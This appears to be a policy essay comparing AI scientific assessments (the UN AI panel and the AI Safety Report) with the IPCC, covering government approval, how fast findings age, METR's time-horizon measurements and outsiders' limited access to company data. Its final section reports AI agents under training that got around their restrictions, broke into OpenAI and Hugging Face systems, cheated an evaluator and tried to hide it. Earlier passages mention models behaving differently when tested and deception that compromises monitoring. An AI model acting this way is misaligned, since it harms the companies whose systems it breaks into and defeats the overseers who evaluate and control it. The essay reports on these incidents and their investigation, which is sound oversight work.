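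They accepted that such a process would be slow, so they wanted a second one alongside it. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes how the two would divide the work. The UN would build consensus among governments on broad policy questions. Another organisation would draw on academic expertise to assess extreme risks on shorter timelines, and feed its work into the UN's.

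The AI Safety Report is recognisably the faster assessment in this plan, but the slower one does not exist yet. The UN AI panel does not fill that role, because it also reports every year and its experts write without governments. Since nobody has tried a slow assessment of AI with deep government involvement, the evidence on whether it would work has to come from the IPCC and from how states have treated the AI Safety Report and the UN panel.

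### Who would use a veto?

Bayer and Crippa found that governments tend to contest the passages of IPCC summaries that affect their own economies. Economic interests in AI are unusually concentrated. According to a United Nations transcript, Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch of the UN AI panel's report that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The makers of almost nine in ten of these models are therefore based in two countries. Some states also own all or part of a developer, as Russia does with Sberbank.

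Under the IPCC's consensus rule, any of these governments could hold up a sentence. They would probably object most to accurate but politically awkward statements, such as the panel's figures on who owns the world's computing power. Governments cut material of this kind from the climate summary in Berlin in 2014, when they removed graphs of emissions by income group.

Scientists writing an AI report would find government objections harder to resist because, as Ho and colleagues noted, they have less settled research to point to than climate scientists do.

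Government approval would also delay an assessment. For the IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science, governments took roughly three months to comment in writing on the final summary and hold the approval session. The UN AI panel published its report five days before the Global Dialogue, so adding the same two steps would have made it miss the meeting it was written for.

Most government comments improve IPCC summaries, but the AI bodies can get this benefit by asking governments for comments, as the AI Safety Report does. Requiring government approval would also let governments insist on changes.

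### Footnotes and two-thirds majorities

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford proposal that UN negotiators had before them in 2025, describes a council of 40 member states. The design was meant to win political support without giving each government a veto. The experts' draft would be the default text. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its disagreement, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and by two thirds if not.

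Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a country join a treaty while objecting to particular paragraphs. The two-thirds rule comes from the General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which use it for important questions. Morse and colleagues preferred it to the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report needs a procedure that can overcome political obstacles.

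Letting governments record objections in footnotes would work well when only one government objects to a sentence, because the sentence would stay in the report.

A large coalition, however, would have more power than it has at the IPCC. Twenty-seven governments could rewrite a finding over the objections of the experts who wrote it, whereas delegates at an IPCC session generally can't change a statement without the authors' consent. Fourteen governments could block approval of the whole report, and the proposal doesn't explain what would happen then.

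Coalitions of that size are not hard to find. In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft won 58 per cent of the votes for and against, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule.

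That vote was on a resolution, and governments might approve a scientific report more readily. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reported that Russia had proposed the draft, which concerned support for the work of the UN AI panel and the Global Dialogue. Some of the opposition may have been to Russia's sponsorship. Still, the EU had welcomed the panel in February, so even supporters of a scientific body can vote against a text about it.

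### The United States and the three bodies

In just over five weeks at the start of 2026, the United States turned away from all three.

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations, conventions and treaties. The memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity and the UN climate treaty. It also lists the United Nations University, which later helped the UN AI panel edit its first report. The White House said many of the 66 promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" that conflicted with American sovereignty and economic strength, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

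American delegations had been approving IPCC summaries for three decades, so if approval creates a sense of ownership, the United States should have had some. That may have made earlier administrations more reluctant to leave, but it did not stop this one from leaving.

The AI Safety Report followed on 3 February. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Department of Commerce, which had been involved the year before, did not explain why, so it isn't clear whether officials disliked the content or wanted fewer international commitments. If the 2024 rules on dissent still applied, the American nominee could have asked for a footnote. This is only one case, but it suggests that a right to record dissent in a footnote won't keep a government in a process it wants to leave.

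On 12 February, the General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert. It records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

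The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she also refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

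A formal role for governments might have answered the last complaint, since the US could have watched the selection from inside. But it would have made the other complaints worse, because a government that fears authoritarian influence over a UN panel is unlikely to be reassured if China and Russia must approve the panel's wording.

The panel's early history also suggests that consensus does not guarantee a government's lasting support. The United States let the General Assembly create the panel without a vote in August 2025, but registered a "strong objection" to it less than six months later.

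The United States is still open to some international work on AI. Lovelace said that it would support cooperation among "like-minded nations". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June the United States hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, and signed a statement on AI with 34 other countries. But the statement commits its signatories to a pro-growth approach, and Pax Silica doesn't assess scientific evidence.

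### China and the panel's other supporters

China voted for the panel and nominates an adviser to the AI Safety Report. At the appointment meeting, its delegate wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect countries at different stages of development.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. In a closed discussion of the summer's summits later that month, which Tanner and colleagues summarise without naming the speakers, participants noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined. Some thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. Its stated purpose is cooperation on innovation, so it doesn't compete directly with the UN AI panel as a source of evidence, but a government with its own forum depends less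 on what happens at the UN.

A government risks fairly little by supporting a panel that can't study military AI and has not yet said much to embarrass it. China's role in the dispute over the IPCC's timetable suggests that its support for a scientific body can weaken when the body's reports become useful in a negotiation.

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel too. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and a group of other countries including Canada and South Korea, said the panel's independence was essential to its legitimacy and called on the members to uphold it. The British delegate wanted the panel to be trusted as independent and rigorous. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked for fair inclusion in AI governance. In the UN's account of the meeting, no delegate asked for the right to approve a report.

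The developing countries had wanted a looser link during the negotiations, and they may have stopped raising the issue because they had already lost. Even so, several of the governments that spoke in favour of the panel cited its independence as a reason to trust it, and none of them publicly complained that they had no control over the text.

### What the Global Dialogue did with the findings

The panel presented its report in Geneva on the first morning of the Global Dialogue, 6 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the two-day meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

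In the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Bengio told the delegates that policy recommendations would be their job. He then said that, in his own opinion, the world's current path was seriously dangerous and member states needed to "wake up". António Guterres used the findings to support requests including common baselines for frontier systems, a child safety pledge by AI companies and a global fund to build skills and computing power in poorer countries. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, answered doubts about the UN's mandate by pointing out that the UN Charter commits members to cooperate on international economic and social problems.

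The American contribution was modest. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. In its statement, the EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

The Dialogue was not set up to produce commitments. One of its co-chairs, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, said at the opening that it aimed to understand differences and find areas of convergence. Its main result was a summary that he and his fellow co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, published by early September. They saw four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

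- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Persistent gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

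Some of this is close to the panel's report. The panel had also found that countries are divided by their capacity to influence AI's development, not only by their access to it. But none of the four areas covers the panel's finding that nobody can reliably keep control of highly autonomous systems, or its figures on how fast AI's capabilities are growing.

The consultations before the Dialogue help to explain the difference. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups ranked safety first. Governments seem to have taken from the science mainly what they already wanted to discuss. That is ordinary political behaviour, and the climate negotiators who copied the IPCC's figures into the stocktake had preferences too.

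Participants in the July discussion were mildly encouraged. They thought the panel's report had helped extend the UN's agenda beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and several saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and could not see what would result from them.

### Would approval have changed any of this?

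Government approval would probably not have kept the United States involved. It withdrew from three bodies within weeks of each other: one whose summaries it could block, one where it could comment, and one where it had no role in the text. The simplest explanation is that it objected to international bodies of this kind, whatever their rules. With an approval process, it could have stayed away, as it has from recent IPCC meetings, or attended and used the consensus requirement to block findings it disliked.

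Approval might have had more effect on governments that neither oppose the panel nor have much to do with it. Ministers from countries with few AI researchers might have read the report more closely if their own officials had negotiated it. Negotiation would also have changed the report. Given how governments ranked their priorities, an approved summary would probably have covered capacity-building more and loss of control less. Many governments would have found that more useful, and it is hard to call it a distortion if the sentences were accurate. But it would have been worse for readers who rely on the summary to learn about risks their governments haven't thought of.

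The panel's text is already a compromise. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern" because 40 scientists had to agree on it and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. If 193 governments also had to agree, the text would very likely express less concern.

Government approval of an IPCC sentence is valuable mainly when governments bargain over commitments, and they don't do that in the Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs could write their summary without anyone agreeing to the panel's findings, and those findings didn't require any government to give anything up. If governments had approved the panel's report line by line, it would still have gone to the same plenary and probably led to much the same summary.

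The AI Safety Report has had some influence on law without government approval. Participants in the July discussion said that California's SB 53, which requires public reporting of certain AI risks, draws partly on the report, and that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appears in Chinese AI law. The speakers are anonymous and lawmakers could have found these categories elsewhere, but this is better evidence of influence than anything ministers said in New Delhi. The lawmakers seem to have wanted a usable list of risks, whether or not diplomats had agreed on it.

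The argument for approval would be stronger if governments began to negotiate obligations on AI, such as rules for reporting cross-border incidents. A disputed fact could then delay an agreement, and a sentence that every government had already accepted would save time. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, although the panel's members will still be serving.

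## Can an assessment keep up with a field that changes within months?

Government approval would add about three months to an AI assessment. The two AI bodies avoid that delay, but developers still release new models while researchers do their studies and the experts find that research, write about it and get their text checked.

### Where the time goes

Some of the delay comes before an assessment starts. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites two versions of one study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The first is a web post from March 2025, and the second is a conference paper dated 2026. If the panel accepted only peer-reviewed work, it would have had to wait at least nine months for the conference paper, and by then the headline result was out of date. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person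 would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best model's time horizon on software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026 it was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Research on AI's effects takes even longer. METR can test a new model within weeks, but economists studying whether AI puts people out of work need employment records from before and after employers adopted it.

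The three bodies then spend very different amounts of time on their own work.

| Stage | IPCC, 2021 physical science volume | AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN AI panel, July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | May 2017 to January 2018 | February to July 2025 | Part of the four months between first meeting and launch |
| Drafting and review | About three years, with two rounds of review | About seven months, with several groups of reviewers | About a month and a half of writing, with no mention of outside review |
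| Latest evidence | January 2021, six months before publication | Developments during 2025, with publication in early February 2026 | May 2026, a month before publication |
| Government approval | About three months, including written comments | None | None |
| Next full edition | Spring 2028 at the earliest | Probably 2027 | 2027 |

The IPCC volume was only about six months behind the literature when it was published. But it remains the IPCC's main assessment of the subject until the next one appears, and by then its evidence will be more than seven years old. Climate scientists can accept that for many findings. The world is warming by about 0.2°C per decade, so a six-year-old temperature figure is wrong by little more than a tenth of a degree.

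Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the cycles of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart "infamously long", but points out that they leave time for extensive review, so the finished reports stand up to scrutiny. The UN AI panel saved much of its time by skipping that review.

### How much changes in the meantime

METR's estimates give a rough idea of how far the field moves during each of these delays. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. The UN AI panel's report put the doubling time at four to seven months, so the table also shows both ends of that range.

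| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months, from the UN AI panel's first meeting to its report | 2.2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| One year, between annual reports | 10 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Six years, roughly an IPCC cycle | 1 million times | 260,000 times | 1,200 times |

At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about 1.1 times in the UN AI panel's four months and 3.3 times in a yearly cycle. This is a minor problem for annual reports, since readers can allow for it if they know the date of each figure.

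Six years would bring 20 doublings. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November, and 20 doublings of that would be about 28 million hours, or 14,000 years of full-time work. Nobody could set such a task or time a person doing it, so the six-year row shows only that no such extrapolation is usable. Both ends of the panel's range looked reasonable in July, but after six years they differ by a factor of about 200.

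The yearly figure needs some caution too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst reran METR's calculations with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's estimate of the growth rate therefore seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons.

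A tenfold increase in the time horizon also isn't a tenfold increase in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks may also differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If he is right, an assessment of what AI does in real workplaces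 will stay current longer than an assessment of how it performs on tests.

### What aged and what lasted

Most findings in the two AI reports of 2026 should still hold because the reports are recent, but several of their numbers are already out of date.

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" do some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Much of the gap between that half hour and METR's 27 hours comes from a difference in definition, so it doesn't show that AI improved more than fiftyfold by November. METR counts tasks that a model completes only half the time, and by that measure its figure was already about five hours in January. If the reliable half hour has grown at the same rate as METR's figure, it would now be a little over three hours.

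The same report put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at "at least 700 million". By July, the UN AI panel was reporting more than a billion users of conversational AI. The February figure is still true as a minimum, but a minister who quotes it today will understate the number of users by about a third.

Parts of the panel's report also aged quickly. The panel cited tests in which AI agents beat human researchers at AI engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour ones, and warned that these results were a lower bound because models had improved since. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The panel also expected that, if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days, and a time horizon of 27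 hours is more than three working days.

The panel was more careful about jobs. It reported a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but it also cited Danish data that showed almost no effect, and said the evidence didn't allow a clear conclusion. New data is less likely to overturn that judgement because it doesn't depend on the exact size of either figure.

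The AI Safety Report's description of capabilities as "jagged", meaning that systems do well at some difficult tasks and badly at others that look easier, has also held up, though the weak spots may have moved. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The panel's warning that capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them has held up too, and METR said much the same in the title of its November report.

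In this small sample, statements about how much AI can do went out of date within months, while statements about the direction of change, its unevenness and the gaps in the evidence remained accurate. Assessors can't make capability figures last, but they can date each one, state the success rate it assumes, and give a minimum or a range, so that a reader in another ministry knows how far to trust it.

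### Is the evidence dilemma real?

Both AI reports explain why policymakers find AI so hard to deal with by pointing to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The AI Safety Report gives about equal weight to the dangers of acting too early and too late, while the panel's executive summary mostly stresses the danger of acting too late.

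The dilemma depends on two assumptions that are not always true: that strong evidence will arrive if a government waits for it, and that early action is costly or hard to undo.

Cybersecurity is probably the best example of the dilemma. The panel's report describes a benchmark called CyberGym, in which an AI agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models to look for them. This is strong evidence, but by the time it arrived, the capability already existed and the developers had decided by themselves which organisations could use it. A government that started training more security staff when the score was 22.6 per cent would have wasted little if progress had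 then stopped.

The dilemma fits employment less well, because waiting hasn't settled how AI affects jobs. The panel suggests that the same technology affects countries differently because their institutions differ. If so, a finance minister in Nairobi or Jakarta could wait years for conclusive American evidence and still not know what to expect at home. The sensible early step is to collect local data, and the panel says national statistical systems need updating to do this.

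Many early measures, such as incident reporting, independent testing and better statistics, cost fairly little and produce some of the missing evidence, and a government can drop them later. The panel lists several such measures and concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". That seems right for these measures, but it is less reassuring when a government has to decide whether to stop the release of a powerful model, since a mistake in either direction could do serious harm and a year of extra data might come too late to help.

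The main argument for publishing assessments faster is that it can shorten the period in which governments have to guess, although they would still have to decide for themselves which mistake to risk.

### What faster formats lose

The Key Updates to the AI Safety Report are short because each covers only part of the subject. Governments got both of the 2025 updates before the full edition came out in February 2026. But how worrying a new capability is depends partly on whether the safeguards against its misuse work, and readers of the October update on capabilities had to wait a month for the one on safeguards. The team was also drafting the 2026 edition while it worked on the updates. Publishing more often leaves reviewers less time for each text, and most of them have other jobs.

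The UN AI panel's thematic briefs can respond to particular events. The first, published on 21 September 2026, examined a security breach that OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier. AI time horizons grow by about half in two months at the rate METR has measured, so the brief was still reasonably current.

Oweke notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released this brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In its announcement, the panel declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one incident, even with support from wider research, and outside reviewers would probably have asked for milder wording.

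They might also have questioned the choice of subject. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had picked this incident first, and why it treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model rather than of the company's oversight. The panel did acknowledge that basic security practices had been overlooked, so the criticism is a little one-sided. But the critics could only make it after publication, when most diplomats who would read the brief had probably done so.

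A panel that publishes quickly can also mistake noise for a trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". She also cautioned against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported up to 27 hours. It had introduced new, harder tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast than she seems to have expected in March. A panel that had rushed out a brief that spring might have announced an acceleration that it later had to qualify.

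A living document, which its authors revise whenever they have something new, is faster than either format. One example is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR says it updates periodically with new measurements. This works well for numbers but less well for a text that diplomats want to cite, since two delegations that open the page a month apart may find different figures.

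Readers of a living document also have to work out whether an update reflects a change in the world or only in the method. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Anyone who saw only the new figure could have mistaken this for a sudden acceleration in AI. METR labels its versions and published the old and new estimates side by side, which is good practice, but readers still have to check. Outside experts are also unlikely to review every small change before it goes live.

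The IPCC's error protocol doesn't allow anyone to add new findings to a finished chapter. An AI body could also keep its reviewed annual text fixed, but move the fast-changing numbers into a dated table that a small team updates. The UN AI panel has said that its report will be "updated progressively throughout the year", though so far it has mostly done this through separate briefs.

### Can AI read the literature instead?

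Writers also have to cope with the amount of material. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, receives more than 20,000 submissions a month in AI, physics, mathematics and other fields. That is more than the roughly 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2021 volume, though only some of the submissions are about AI.

AI tools can speed up part of an assessment. According to the panel's July report, they can cut the work of screening literature (deciding which papers are relevant) by roughly 60 per cent in some settings. But screening is only one stage. If it took a quarter of the writers' time, a 60 per cent saving would shorten their work by 15 per cent, and reviewers would still need just as long to read the draft.

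Buck and colleagues, who all have roles in the IPCC's current cycle, distinguish three possible uses of AI in an assessment: finding papers, drafting the synthesis, and explaining the finished report to readers. They imagine four futures that differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the work it does. They present these as thought experiments, not predictions.

| | People do most of the work | AI does most of the work |
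|---|---|---|
| **People trust AI** | "Superior truth machine": rival groups use AI to produce their own versions of the report from the same papers | "Rise of the agents": AI agents screen papers and update draft chapters, and authors check them |
| **People distrust AI** | "Anticipatory resistance": authors hold back from tools that could help them, and struggle to keep up | "Public backlash": critics use any sign of AI involvement to discredit the report |

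Rival reports may be the most serious threat to an AI assessment. An interest group could publish one within days of a new model's release, months before the official body finished its review. The rival report could look as thorough as the official one, and the official body could only respond that named experts had argued over its own text and were prepared to defend it. That response would be less convincing if the experts had let AI do most of the synthesis.

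Buck and colleagues argue that the IPCC's value lies partly in the discussions through which hundreds of scientists reach a shared understanding, and that faster drafting doesn't speed up those discussions. Reviewing is also harder when AI writes the draft. As the UN AI panel explains in its report, language models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, so a mistake may read as smoothly as the text around it.

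Refusing to use AI tools also has drawbacks. One survey that Buck and colleagues cite found that non-native English speakers need 91 per cent more time to read a scientific paper in English. Good translation could therefore greatly help a panel with members from 37 countries, and officials who have to review a long draft in a second or third language. The IPCC would need the consensus of its member governments to adopt a comprehensive policy on AI, which could take years, but the AI bodies can probably decide for themselves.

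The best tools for reading the literature come from the companies that an AI assessment covers, a problem climate scientists don't have. If writers used a frontier developer's model to choose papers for a chapter on that developer's safety record, readers could reasonably ask what the model had left out. Running the same search with competing companies' models would help, as would publishing the list of papers each one rejected.

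## What can a panel assess when the key data is inside companies?

Reading faster doesn't help with evidence that nobody has published. IPCC authors seldom have this problem with the physical science of climate. NASA, the UK's Met Office and the non-profit Berkeley Earth each compile a record of global temperatures from largely the same public measurements, so an error in one record shows up against the others. Dozens of research groups also run the same experiments on their own climate models and share the output through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. In 2021 the IPCC's authors could see that some of the newest models warmed too fast, and they allowed for it in their projections. (Research on cutting emissions is less open.)

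Most important AI models belong to companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025 came from the private sector. Private firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and they hold most of the evidence on how those decisions turned out. An assessor would want at least four kinds of it:

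- *Training details* help to explain why a model behaves as it does. They can also reveal whether it had already seen the answers to a test, in which case a high score means little.
- *Internal test results* include the unfavourable ones. According to the panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and the developers largely design the tests as well.
- *Usage data* show what people actually do with AI. Some developers publish aggregated patterns, but they have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, so an assessor can't easily compare one company with another.
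- *Unreleased models* show how far the technology has really got.

The law requires some disclosures, but the panel concludes that assurance of safety still depends largely on developers' goodwill.

The 91 per cent figure measures who makes the models, not how secret they are. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and examine its internals, though usually without the training data needed to reproduce it. Research on these open-weight models provides some of the missing evidence, but closed models may have different training and safeguards, so the results may not apply to them.

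### What each level of access can establish

What outsiders can learn about a closed model depends on how much access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. *Black-box* access means sending the model queries and reading its answers. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. *White-box* access gives full access to the model's internals. The public has a weak form of black-box access, because people can use the model only after release, its safeguards may hide what it can do, and usage limits may allow too few queries for statistically meaningful tests.

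Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked out which claims an auditor of an AI company could support with more or less access. They proposed four levels of assurance:

| Assurance | Access | What an auditor could conclude | What an auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks of queries to several versions of a model, plus some company documents | The tests found no sign that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
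| Moderate | Months with some internals, samples of training and test logs, and staff interviews | The company's own tests happened as described, and it followed its release rules | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| High | Years with full internals, training data and records of computing use | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
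| Very high | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several audit teams | The company is keeping to an agreement, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, only the first of these was existing practice. Brundage and colleagues hoped the second would be ready by the middle of the year and thought the other two were not yet feasible. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. The group includes Bengio and employees of several organisations that test AI models, so some of them have an interest in more auditing, but the reasoning in the table does not depend on who does the auditing.

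Both AI assessments could state what access each finding was based on. "Outside testers found no dangerous capability" is stronger evidence if the testers had a year with the training logs than if they had three weeks of queries, and a minister can't tell from that sentence alone which they had.

Deeper access also matters more as models get better at recognising tests, because a tester who sees only the answers would struggle to notice if a model behaved differently during a test. According to the panel, researchers can train a second program to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders could use this method on closed models only if developers gave them much more access than they usually do.

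After an incident, access also determines which causes an investigator can rule out. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant at a financial firm that starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Somebody may have corrupted its training data or the documents it consults, or the developer may have changed the model. The firm has the logs and can check the documents, and the developer can test whether training caused the fault. A regulator who has only the assistant's answers must infer the cause with much less confidence. If the developer has quietly updated the model since, the regulator may not be able to reproduce the fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard mechanism for developers to disclose evidence in such cases.

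### Should an assessment use evidence it calls weak?

Both AI assessments warn about companies testing their own products, but have to cite many of those tests. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, such as benchmark scores and the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. They wanted the panel to state how it corrects for this.

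They are right that the panel gives no such explanation. But their examples include different kinds of sources. The doubling time comes from METR, which depends on developers for access but makes its own measurements. The panel took its chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research group. One of those benchmarks is FrontierMath, on which the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI wrote the benchmark, but OpenAI commissioned many of the questions. A reader judging the scores would want to know this, although it doesn't make them wrong.

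The simplest correction would be to label each figure by origin, showing whether it comes from the developer alone, from outsiders who worked on data the developer selected, or from outsiders who designed and ran their own tests. This would add a few words to each finding. The InterAcademy Council suggested a similar label for unreviewed sources, but the IPCC did not adopt it.

Where a finding comes from is only a rough guide to its quality. A company is more believable when it admits a security failure than when it announces a success, so a good label would also record whether the finding serves the interests of its source.

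An assessor also has to decide how to interpret a refusal to share data. If a client refuses access without good reason, financial auditors can qualify their opinion of its accounts, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences too. A scientific panel should probably not assume the worst, because a company may have sound legal or security reasons to refuse. But it could publish a list of what it asked for and who declined, which would make refusing at least a little embarrassing.

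### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Nearly all the direct evidence for the UN panel's September brief came from inside two companies. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

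The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research, according to the panel's web page for the brief. Only METR's investigation gave a detailed outside view of what had happened at OpenAI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They took no payment but spent roughly $400,000 in free credits for running AI models. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what individual agents had done and written. It invited them back twice, the second time with a fuller set of records,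 because they had pointed out gaps.

This was far more access than outsiders usually get, but it had limits:

- OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as was a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- The investigators did not examine OpenAI's internal investigation or the fixes it planned.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than a hundred.
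- METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.
- There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called often unreliable.

According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, and anyone whose access depends on a company's goodwill must feel the same pressure, whether or not they mention it.

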